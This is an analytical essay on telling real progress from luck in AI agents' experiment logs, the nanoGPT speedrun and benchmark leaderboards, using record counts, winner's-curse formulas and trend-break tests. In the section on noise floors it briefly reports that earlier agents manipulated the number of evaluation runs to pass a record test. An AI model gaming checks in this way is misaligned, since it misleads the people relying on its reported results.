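| Scored experiments | Kept edits after the baseline | Expected from noise alone | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6 | 3.1 | 7% |
| 83 | 14 | 4.0 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 125 | 22 | 4.4 | 1 in 500 million |
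| 276 | 28 | 5.2 | 1 in 400 billion |

For the shortest log, significance at the 5% level depends on whether the seven kept results include the baseline. The probability is 7% if they do and 2.4% if they do not.

In the session with 125 scored experiments, two of the largest gains, from halving the batch size and making the network deeper, repeated discoveries from an earlier session. Repeating a known improvement is good evidence that it is real, but the resulting records are a poor measure of the agent's ability to find new improvements.

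Some reports omit the number of kept edits, so readers cannot compare it with the number expected by chance. For example, Kahn relates that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments, but does not say how many edits were kept.

### Lucky edits among the real ones

Even when the test rejects the null, most of the kept edits may not be improvements. After a large real gain, the count starts again, as it does after a sudden drop in a loss curve, so the next few useless edits have a good chance of setting records.

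A few large gains can produce many records. If three evenly spaced edits in the log of 83 experiments had brought large gains and the other 79 had done nothing, the log would contain 14.5 records on average: the baseline, the three real gains and 10.5 edits that set records by luck. It actually contained 15. Three large gains would also be enough to produce about 22 kept edits in 700 experiments. The record count therefore rules out pure noise in these logs, but it doesn't show whether the agent found three improvements or fourteen.

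At least one of the fourteen was luck. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a reader pointed out that the last kept improvement in the chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A new seed doesn't change the training method, but it can easily produce a better score. If the current best code has been run once, a second run with another seed has a 1/2 chance of scoring better. If the current best is the best-scoring of m equally good versions, the chance is 1/(m + 1).

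According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, neither the new seed nor a 5% warm-up, another edit kept in the chart, helped in a later session. Unlike a new seed, a warm-up could plausibly have worked, so nobody could have told from its description that its record was luck.

An engineer can look for such edits by removing each kept edit from the final code, one at a time, and training again with several seeds. Prime Intellect did this with the optimizers that its agents assembled for the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps. These rounds made up only about 5% of all runs.

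### When most edits do harm

A search may have improved the code even if its record count is close to the chance figure. That figure assumes that edits are neutral, but many real edits make the code worse and are therefore less likely to set a record by luck, so luck alone would produce fewer records than the chance figure.

Suppose an agent keeps seven edits in 700 experiments. Under the i.i.d. null, it would keep seven or more 41% of the time. But if 665 of the edits are too harmful ever to be kept and the other 35 are neutral, it would keep only 3.2 on average by chance, and seven or more just 2.7% of the time. The discarded scores can help the engineer judge which assumption is closer to the truth. If nearly all of them are far worse than the scores from repeated runs of the current best code, the number of edits with a real chance of being kept is much smaller than the number of experiments.

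In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how often edits help in a related kind of loop. Their agents were Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 items the loop never used.

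The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Most later rewrites therefore made the instruction worse, so 1/n would overstate the number of records to expect from luck.

Some harmful edits are also accepted because they score well by luck. Later edits then start from worse code but still have to beat the lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it from other causes. In a log, lock-in would appear as a long stretch without a new record after a lucky one, even if the agent was still proposing good edits.

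### The winner's curse

The lowest score in a log is usually better than the code deserves, because choosing the best of several noisy measurements favours the ones with good luck. This is the winner's curse. Hu and Tang give a formula for it. Suppose that the true effects of K candidates have a standard deviation of s, and that each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of e. On average, the winner's measured advantage over the other candidates' mean level is inflated, and only this share of its advantage over the average candidate is real:

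s² / (s² + e²)

For example, let s be 3 percentage points and e be 6 points. The top scorer among four candidates will appear about 6.9 points better than the average candidate. The real share of that advantage is 9/45, or 20%, so about 1.4 points are real and the other 5.5 are luck. With 16 test items, Hu and Tang found real shares between 1% and 51%.

The error can build up over many rounds if the loop keeps using the same items. In a study by Hu and Tang, with hypotheses and design fixed in advance, the loop's final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when it selected on 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The problem persisted with a newer model and a good starting instruction. On two tasks, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

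Hu and Tang tried several rules that required stronger evidence to keep an edit, and none reliably beat keep-if-better over a whole run. On question classification, an ordinary significance test lost most of the available improvement because it rejected useful edits along with lucky ones. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items at the end of the run removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

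These figures do not apply directly to training code, which Hu and Tang did not study. Autoresearch measures the loss on about 21 million tokens, so the choice of test items adds much less noise than it does with 16 items. But the seed still adds noise, and every experiment uses the same validation data, so luck probably improves the best score somewhat.

The total improvement gives a rough check on how much luck could explain. In the session of 126 experiments, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. The luckiest of 126 identical runs is typically about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. For noise alone to explain the whole gain, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.011 bits per byte, which is larger than most of the differences that autoresearch agents act on.

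### When the hardware changes

The best scores can also improve because the computer is faster. The SkyPilot team, which develops a tool for launching jobs on clusters, gave an autoresearch agent 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which 698 gave valid results, and lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974.

Thirteen of the processors were Nvidia H100s and three were H200s. An H200 completed about 9% more training steps in five minutes than an H100, so identical code scored about 0.005 lower on the H200. The agent detected this difference and began testing ideas on the H100s and then moving the best two or three to the H200s.

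The scores were not exchangeable once the agent started to send promising code to the faster processors, though they could have been if it had assigned experiments at random throughout. A neutral edit run on an H200 could beat every earlier score from an H100, and a test on the combined log could then indicate a regime change at the point where the agent changed its use of the hardware. In the third phase of the search, the best loss fell from 0.977 to 0.975, but the second figure came from an H200, and the improvement is smaller than the difference between the two kinds of processor. The engineer should analyse each kind separately or compare scores after a fixed number of steps.

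The agent also ran 10 to 13 experiments at once, so each group should count as one weighted position, like a batch of submissions. SkyPilot's write-up marks the new bests on a chart but does not give their number.

### A noise floor for records

The nanoGPT speedrun requires each record to pass a statistical threshold, so that nobody can set one just by finding a good seed. Bakouch (2026) explains this rule in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk on Prime Intellect's experiments.

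Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes the version the company used for 153 runs by agents based on 18 models. The target validation loss was 3.28. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training code eight times, on seeds it could not change, and average a loss below 3.27859. Code with a true average of exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts, which implies that the loss of individual training runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

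The starting code needed 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's test with the stricter average, although the contest had accepted it at 3,250. The rule does not remove the effect of a long search. If an agent submitted 100 versions that were all exactly on the target, the chance that at least one would pass would still be about 10%.

Prime Intellect fixed the number of training runs because earlier agents had manipulated that number to pass the test. Adding runs until the average looks good enough raises the false-alarm rate, just as repeating a significance test after every evaluation does.

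With such a rule, luck alone would rarely produce even one accepted record, so a record count no longer needs to be compared with H_N. Record counts are still hard to use for comparing agents. Two runs with the same model and setup differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours of agent time, so one unusually good sequence of records is weak evidence about the model. The best result, 2,726 steps, came from Claude Fable 5.

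The agents that did well also tended to pay close attention to noise, some of which Prime Intellect had deliberately left for them to discover. In 42 runs, the agent found that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses on a GPU, and that this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Comparing two versions of the code on a shared seed therefore reveals smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

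### Dating a change in the search

The roughly 10,000 runs from Prime Intellect's earlier project in May 2026 would be good material for a change-point test, since the company published the logs. They would need preparation first because their final losses are not directly comparable. The runs varied in their number of training steps, and an agent sometimes stopped a run before the learning rate had come down.

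The way the agents found ideas also changed at known points. In the first phase, the agent based on Anthropic's Claude reached 3,100 steps. Prime Intellect then told the agents to pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the next two phases, without that restriction, the Claude agent reached 3,040 and then 2,930 steps.

Some of this progress came from other people's work. An important optimizer change, Contra-Muon, was already public, but the Claude agent found it only after Prime Intellect restarted the agent and it downloaded recent contest entries. If a record test placed a change near that restart, the date would be informative, but the cause would be access to new ideas rather than a better ability to invent them. To tell these causes apart, the engineer needs to log restarts, new instructions and outside sources alongside the scores.

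## Speedruns and benchmark leaderboards

Unlike an agent's experiment log, a public leaderboard rarely shows failed attempts. The nanoGPT speedrun is a well-documented example. Its main track measures the time, not the number of training steps, that contestants need to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on eight H100 processors. In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

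### How many attempts luck would need

We don't know how many attempts those contributors made, but we can calculate how many they would have needed to set 77 records by luck. Under the i.i.d. null, N attempts produce about ln N + 0.577 records on average. Setting this equal to 77 gives ln N = 76.4, so N is about 10^33. Even a 5% chance of 77 records would require about 10^27 attempts. Running these one after another at the final speed of 86 seconds each would take more than 10^21 years. Luck alone therefore did not produce the list, no matter how many failed attempts it omits.

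The exact count depends on how contributors package their work, but it matters little here. Record 20 combined five changes, while records 6 and 7 came on the same day. Even if the 77 records were merged into 30 larger ones, it would take about 6 trillion attempts to produce an average of 30 records by luck.

The same calculation is much less useful for a short leaderboard. Eight records have about a 5% chance of occurring in only 50 attempts, so an analyst who sees eight records and no failures cannot rule out luck.

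Even for the speedrun, the calculation rules out only the possibility that there was no progress. Contestants start from the current record's code, so their improvements accumulate. Steady, accelerating or slowing progress could each produce 77 records.

### Did the pace change?

KellerJordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's own page, gives dates and times for the first 21 records. METR's totals supply the rest.

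| Period | Records | Time at the end (minutes) | Speed-up during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 6 June 2024 | 2 | 31.4 | 1.4 times |
| 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 19 | 2.93 | 10.7 times |
| 27 January 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 1.43 | 2.1 times |

The best time barely changed at the start of the last period and was still close to three minutes in July 2025. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months, and to 86 seconds by March 2026.

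A rule change explains a little of the standstill. After record 21, the contest began timing ten previously untimed opening steps and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. The same code now took 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933, so a new version had to save almost four seconds to match the old figure. The speed-up in the last row of the table is relative to the new timing.

Several explanations for the rest are consistent with the dates. Contributors may have run out of ideas and later found new ones, or fewer people may have been trying in the spring. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record throughout, the 19 records in the 114 days to 26 January 2025 and the 56 records after that should be roughly proportional to the number of attempts in each period.

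- If there were 2.9 times as many attempts in the later period, the success rate did not change.
- If the numbers of attempts were equal, the success rate almost certainly rose. Chance would produce so many late records less than once in 50,000 cases.
- If there were six times as many later attempts, the success rate probably fell. Chance would produce so few late records only about 1% of the time.

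Nobody can choose between these without knowing the number of attempts. The change-point and gap tests also fail without it, because they need each record's position among all the attempts, not its date.

The number of contributors is a weak indicator of the number of attempts. The contest's page listed nine contributors in February 2025, and METR counted 36 by March 2026. But both figures leave out people who tried but never set a record, and one contributor can make thousands of attempts, as Prime Intellect's agents did. Four of METR's 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR could not find out how many failed attempts preceded them or how much computing power they took.

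METR's classification of the ideas is better evidence of a change than the dates are. Most of the first 20 records applied or adapted published techniques, and only one introduced an idea that originated in the contest, the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records did. Overall, techniques applied directly account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques for 3.0-fold and original ideas for 1.6-fold. This fits contestants having used most of the easy published techniques by early 2025 and then having to invent their own. However, the classification required judgement, and METR made it with help from an AI coding assistant.

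The record has fallen further since METR's tally. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that a group called Recursive_SI had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

### What athletics can teach about participation

The same question arises with sports records, and athletics has better data. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, used the best result of every year, including years without a record. They calculated the average and standard deviation of these results over a reference period, then the best result to expect in the next period if nothing changed. If the yearly results are normally distributed, the best of 12 years should be about 1.63 standard deviations better than the average.

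For example, the winning times in the men's 100 metres at the German championships from 1973 to 1984 averaged 10.35 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The predicted best for the next 12 years was 10.15, and the actual best was 10.16. In the 110 metres hurdles, the prediction was 13.58 seconds and the actual best was 13.05, so hurdlers really had become faster.

Only four of the 22 German events had a best result clearly outside the predicted range: the hurdles, the discus and two walking races. All four results were better than predicted. Worldwide, the best results in 11 of 19 events fell outside the range in the 1990s. Nine were better than predicted, while those in the discus and hammer were worse.

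Gembris and colleagues point out that adding participants has the same effect as adding years. If twice as many equally good athletes compete each year, 12 years offer as many chances as 24 did before. For normally distributed results, that improves the expected best by 0.32 standard deviations, even though the athletes are no better. German reunification raised the population from about 60 million to 80 million but made little difference in most events. The walking races were an exception. Athletes from the former East Germany dominated them immediately afterwards, so the championship results improved partly because new people had entered.

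The same reasoning limits how much participation can explain in the speedrun. If attempts per month had quadrupled after January 2025, the total number of attempts by March 2026 would have been about eight times the January total. Under the i.i.d. null, the expected number of additional records would be ln 8, or about 2.1, but the contest gained 56. Higher participation has a far larger effect when there are real improvements to find, because four times as many people searching will find them up to four times as fast.

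Gembris and colleagues also looked for dates at which a trend changed, using the Chow test. It fits one straight line to the data before a chosen date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the two lines differ. They found temporary declines around 1988, when a ban on blood doping came into force, and 1998, when blood tests became compulsory. The data were sparse, and the timing does not prove that these measures caused the declines. They could look for declines because they had results for every year, not just a list of records, which cannot show a decline.

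### The size of each improvement

Erdil and Sevilla avoid the missing attempts in another way. They predict the size of each improvement from the number of records so far, which every leaderboard shows. Their data on video games cover 25 speedrunning categories with 1,731 records. If R_t is the t-th record time, their model is

ln(R_t / R_(t+1)) = A × t^β × a random factor

The exponent β is negative, so improvements shrink as records accumulate. It averages about −0.93 across the video-game categories, so the typical improvement after the 20th record is about half as large as the one after the 10th. For the 435 machine-learning benchmarks, improvements are measured in the log odds of an error, because error rates cannot go below zero. There β is about −0.57, so improvements shrink more slowly.

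Erdil and Sevilla tested the benchmark model by predicting the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. Always predicting no improvement gave an average error of 16.9%, and the power law reduced this to 10.6%. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 10.8%. They conclude that returns diminish on these benchmarks, but that the data are not enough to establish whether the returns follow a power law. They also found no sign that the benchmarks were close to their limits, but the data end in November 2021, so this is weak evidence about today's benchmarks.

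The model's random factor is large enough that about 2% of improvements are more than seven times the predicted size, so one very large improvement is weak evidence of a new regime. A few of the video-game series switched from slow to faster progress, but none appeared to do so twice. Erdil and Sevilla did not try to model these switches because there were so few.

Their model offers a rough check on the nanoGPT speedrun. The first 20 improvements made training 15 times as fast. If β were −0.93, as in video games, the next 56 should have sped it up by a further factor of about 3.3, but the actual factor was 2.1. This difference is unremarkable given how widely individual improvements vary, and there is no sign of acceleration. More records came in the later period, but each one saved only about 1.3% of the training time on average, compared with 13% earlier.

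Erdil and Sevilla also considered whether records could come from repeated draws from one distribution. If so, and if attempts came at a constant rate, each wait between records should be about e times as long as the last. In their data, the waits were roughly constant or grew slowly, so they rejected the idea without a formal test.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a way that records could continue at a steady rate. If researchers can combine N ideas in 2^N ways, the number of possible attempts doubles with each new idea. This is the F^α scheme with doubling weights. Erdil and Sevilla object that someone who can choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records, so a good fit explains very little. The same objection applies to explaining a burst of records on a leaderboard by assuming a convenient number of hidden attempts.

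### Why the best score is too high

The winner's curse affects leaderboards too, and hidden attempts make it worse. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with programs that predict coin tosses. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right. If 1,000 independent programs try, there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and its owner may believe that the program can predict coin tosses.

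They also calculated the expected best score when every classifier has a true accuracy of exactly 0.90.

| Classifiers | Test items | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 0.9135 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.9173 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.9196 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9096 |

The best score rises with the number of entrants even when no classifier is better than any other. A larger test set reduces this upward bias, and so does similarity between classifiers, because similar classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that results in young fields are often too optimistic because the methods are diverse.

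An inflated best score can also hide real progress. Suppose a new classifier has a true accuracy of about 0.911, which would normally count as significantly better than 0.90. It has only a 10% chance of beating the expected best score of 1,000 weaker classifiers. A leaderboard can therefore go a long time without a record even though people are submitting better methods.

The bias is difficult to correct. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, a 2013 paper on choosing between options with noisy measurements, explains that no estimator of the best option's true value is unbiased in general. It recommends considering the direction of the error. An improvement over the baseline is more credible when the estimate tends to be too low than when it tends to be too high.

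Møllersen and Holsbø propose shrinking the scores towards a common value until simulated contests produce the observed winning score. In a Kaggle contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams, this lowered the estimate for the best classifier from 0.9116 to 0.9050. The true figure for that contest is unknown. In their simulations, the method still overestimated the best classifier's true performance, but by less than the raw best score did.

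This bias does not necessarily change the number of records. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study that built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by around 10%, but the order of the best methods stayed the same. Since records depend only on order, the leading methods would have set the same records on the new tests.

### A jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The previous best was 169, by GPT-6 Astra.

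It is no surprise that GPT-6 Astra lost its place, since the best score had been rising for years. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set a new best between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The line reaches 167.9 on 9 November 2026, when Fable 5.2 came out, and the 90% prediction range for the next record-setting model is about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend, and its score was at the top of that range.

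If the trend had not changed, about one record in 20 would score that high. But people notice the unusual records, and the chance that at least one of 15 lands above its range is 54%. There is also a precedent for a five-point step, since o1 beat o1-mini by six points in December 2024.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by 17 points a year. From Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 27 points a year, but that calculation starts just before a pause. No model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 between June and mid-August, so the best score fell behind the trend line before jumping above it.

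Counting records adds little for the index, even though it includes models that set no record. Epoch AI's data list about 140 models released from o1-mini to mid-August 2026, and 13 of them scored higher than every earlier model. If the scores were i.i.d., the expected number of records would be 5.5, and the probability of 13 or more would be less than 0.3%. The count confirms that models improved, which was already clear. It also understates the evidence for improvement, because many of the 140 were small, cheap models that had no chance of setting a record.

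The question is whether the slope changed, and that requires a trend break test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes one for an earlier period:

1. Fit eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line, two separate lines and several curves that accelerate.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores over the following six months.
3. Add one more observation to the early data and repeat.
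4. Compare the average errors, and check whether leaving out some of the data would change the winner.

On three of four measures of capability, a single straight line fit the data worse than curves that allow acceleration. The best fit used one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and first appeared in September 2024. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data before reasoning models appeared.

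Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases could make progress look faster. Its conclusions held when it repeated the analysis with only the main numbered models of three companies, and with daily values interpolated between records. Epoch AI calls its comparison approximate and warns that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. The later analysis starts the faster trend in September.

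The same method cannot yet show whether November 2026 was another break, because fitting a curve takes at least four or five observations and there are only one or two after the jump. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra has joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. A second high score makes it less likely that the jump was a fluke in one model's result. Neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work tasks, so a jump on the index does not by itself show a similar jump in practical usefulness.

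### Ceilings and hidden variants

A leaderboard can also stop producing records because scores are close to the maximum the test allows, so a long gap between records at that point is not evidence that models have stopped improving. A test with 50 questions allows only 51 different scores, and once a model answers every question correctly, no later model can beat it. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the highest score a model can realistically reach.

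Converting scores to log-odds makes improvements easier to compare near the ceiling. A rise from 95% to 98.1% then counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. But the conversion preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot add a record that the ceiling prevented.

Harder questions can. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimates each model's ability θ from questions of different difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

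1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model that answers every easy question correctly can still show a higher θ on the hard ones. For its fourth measure, Epoch AI also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for ceilings below 100%. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%, halfway between the two.

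Selective reporting increases the number of records, whereas a ceiling reduces it. If developers submit only results that beat the current best, every entry is a record, so the share of entries that are records is worth checking first. In METR's tally it is 100%. In Epoch AI's data it is about one in eleven, which is at least compatible with a list that includes ordinary results.

Selection is less visible when a developer tests several private variants of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best. Under the i.i.d. null, an entry chosen from ten variants counts as ten attempts. Suppose a leaderboard has 90 ordinary entries and the next ten entrants each publish the best of ten variants. Those ten entries will set 0.72 records on average, compared with 0.10 if each entrant had tested a single model. Records would be nearly seven times as frequent even though the models had not improved.

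Real variants of one model resemble each other, so the effect would usually be smaller. Organisers can measure it by counting private tests as attempts, or remove most of it by rescoring the chosen variant on new questions before listing it publicly.
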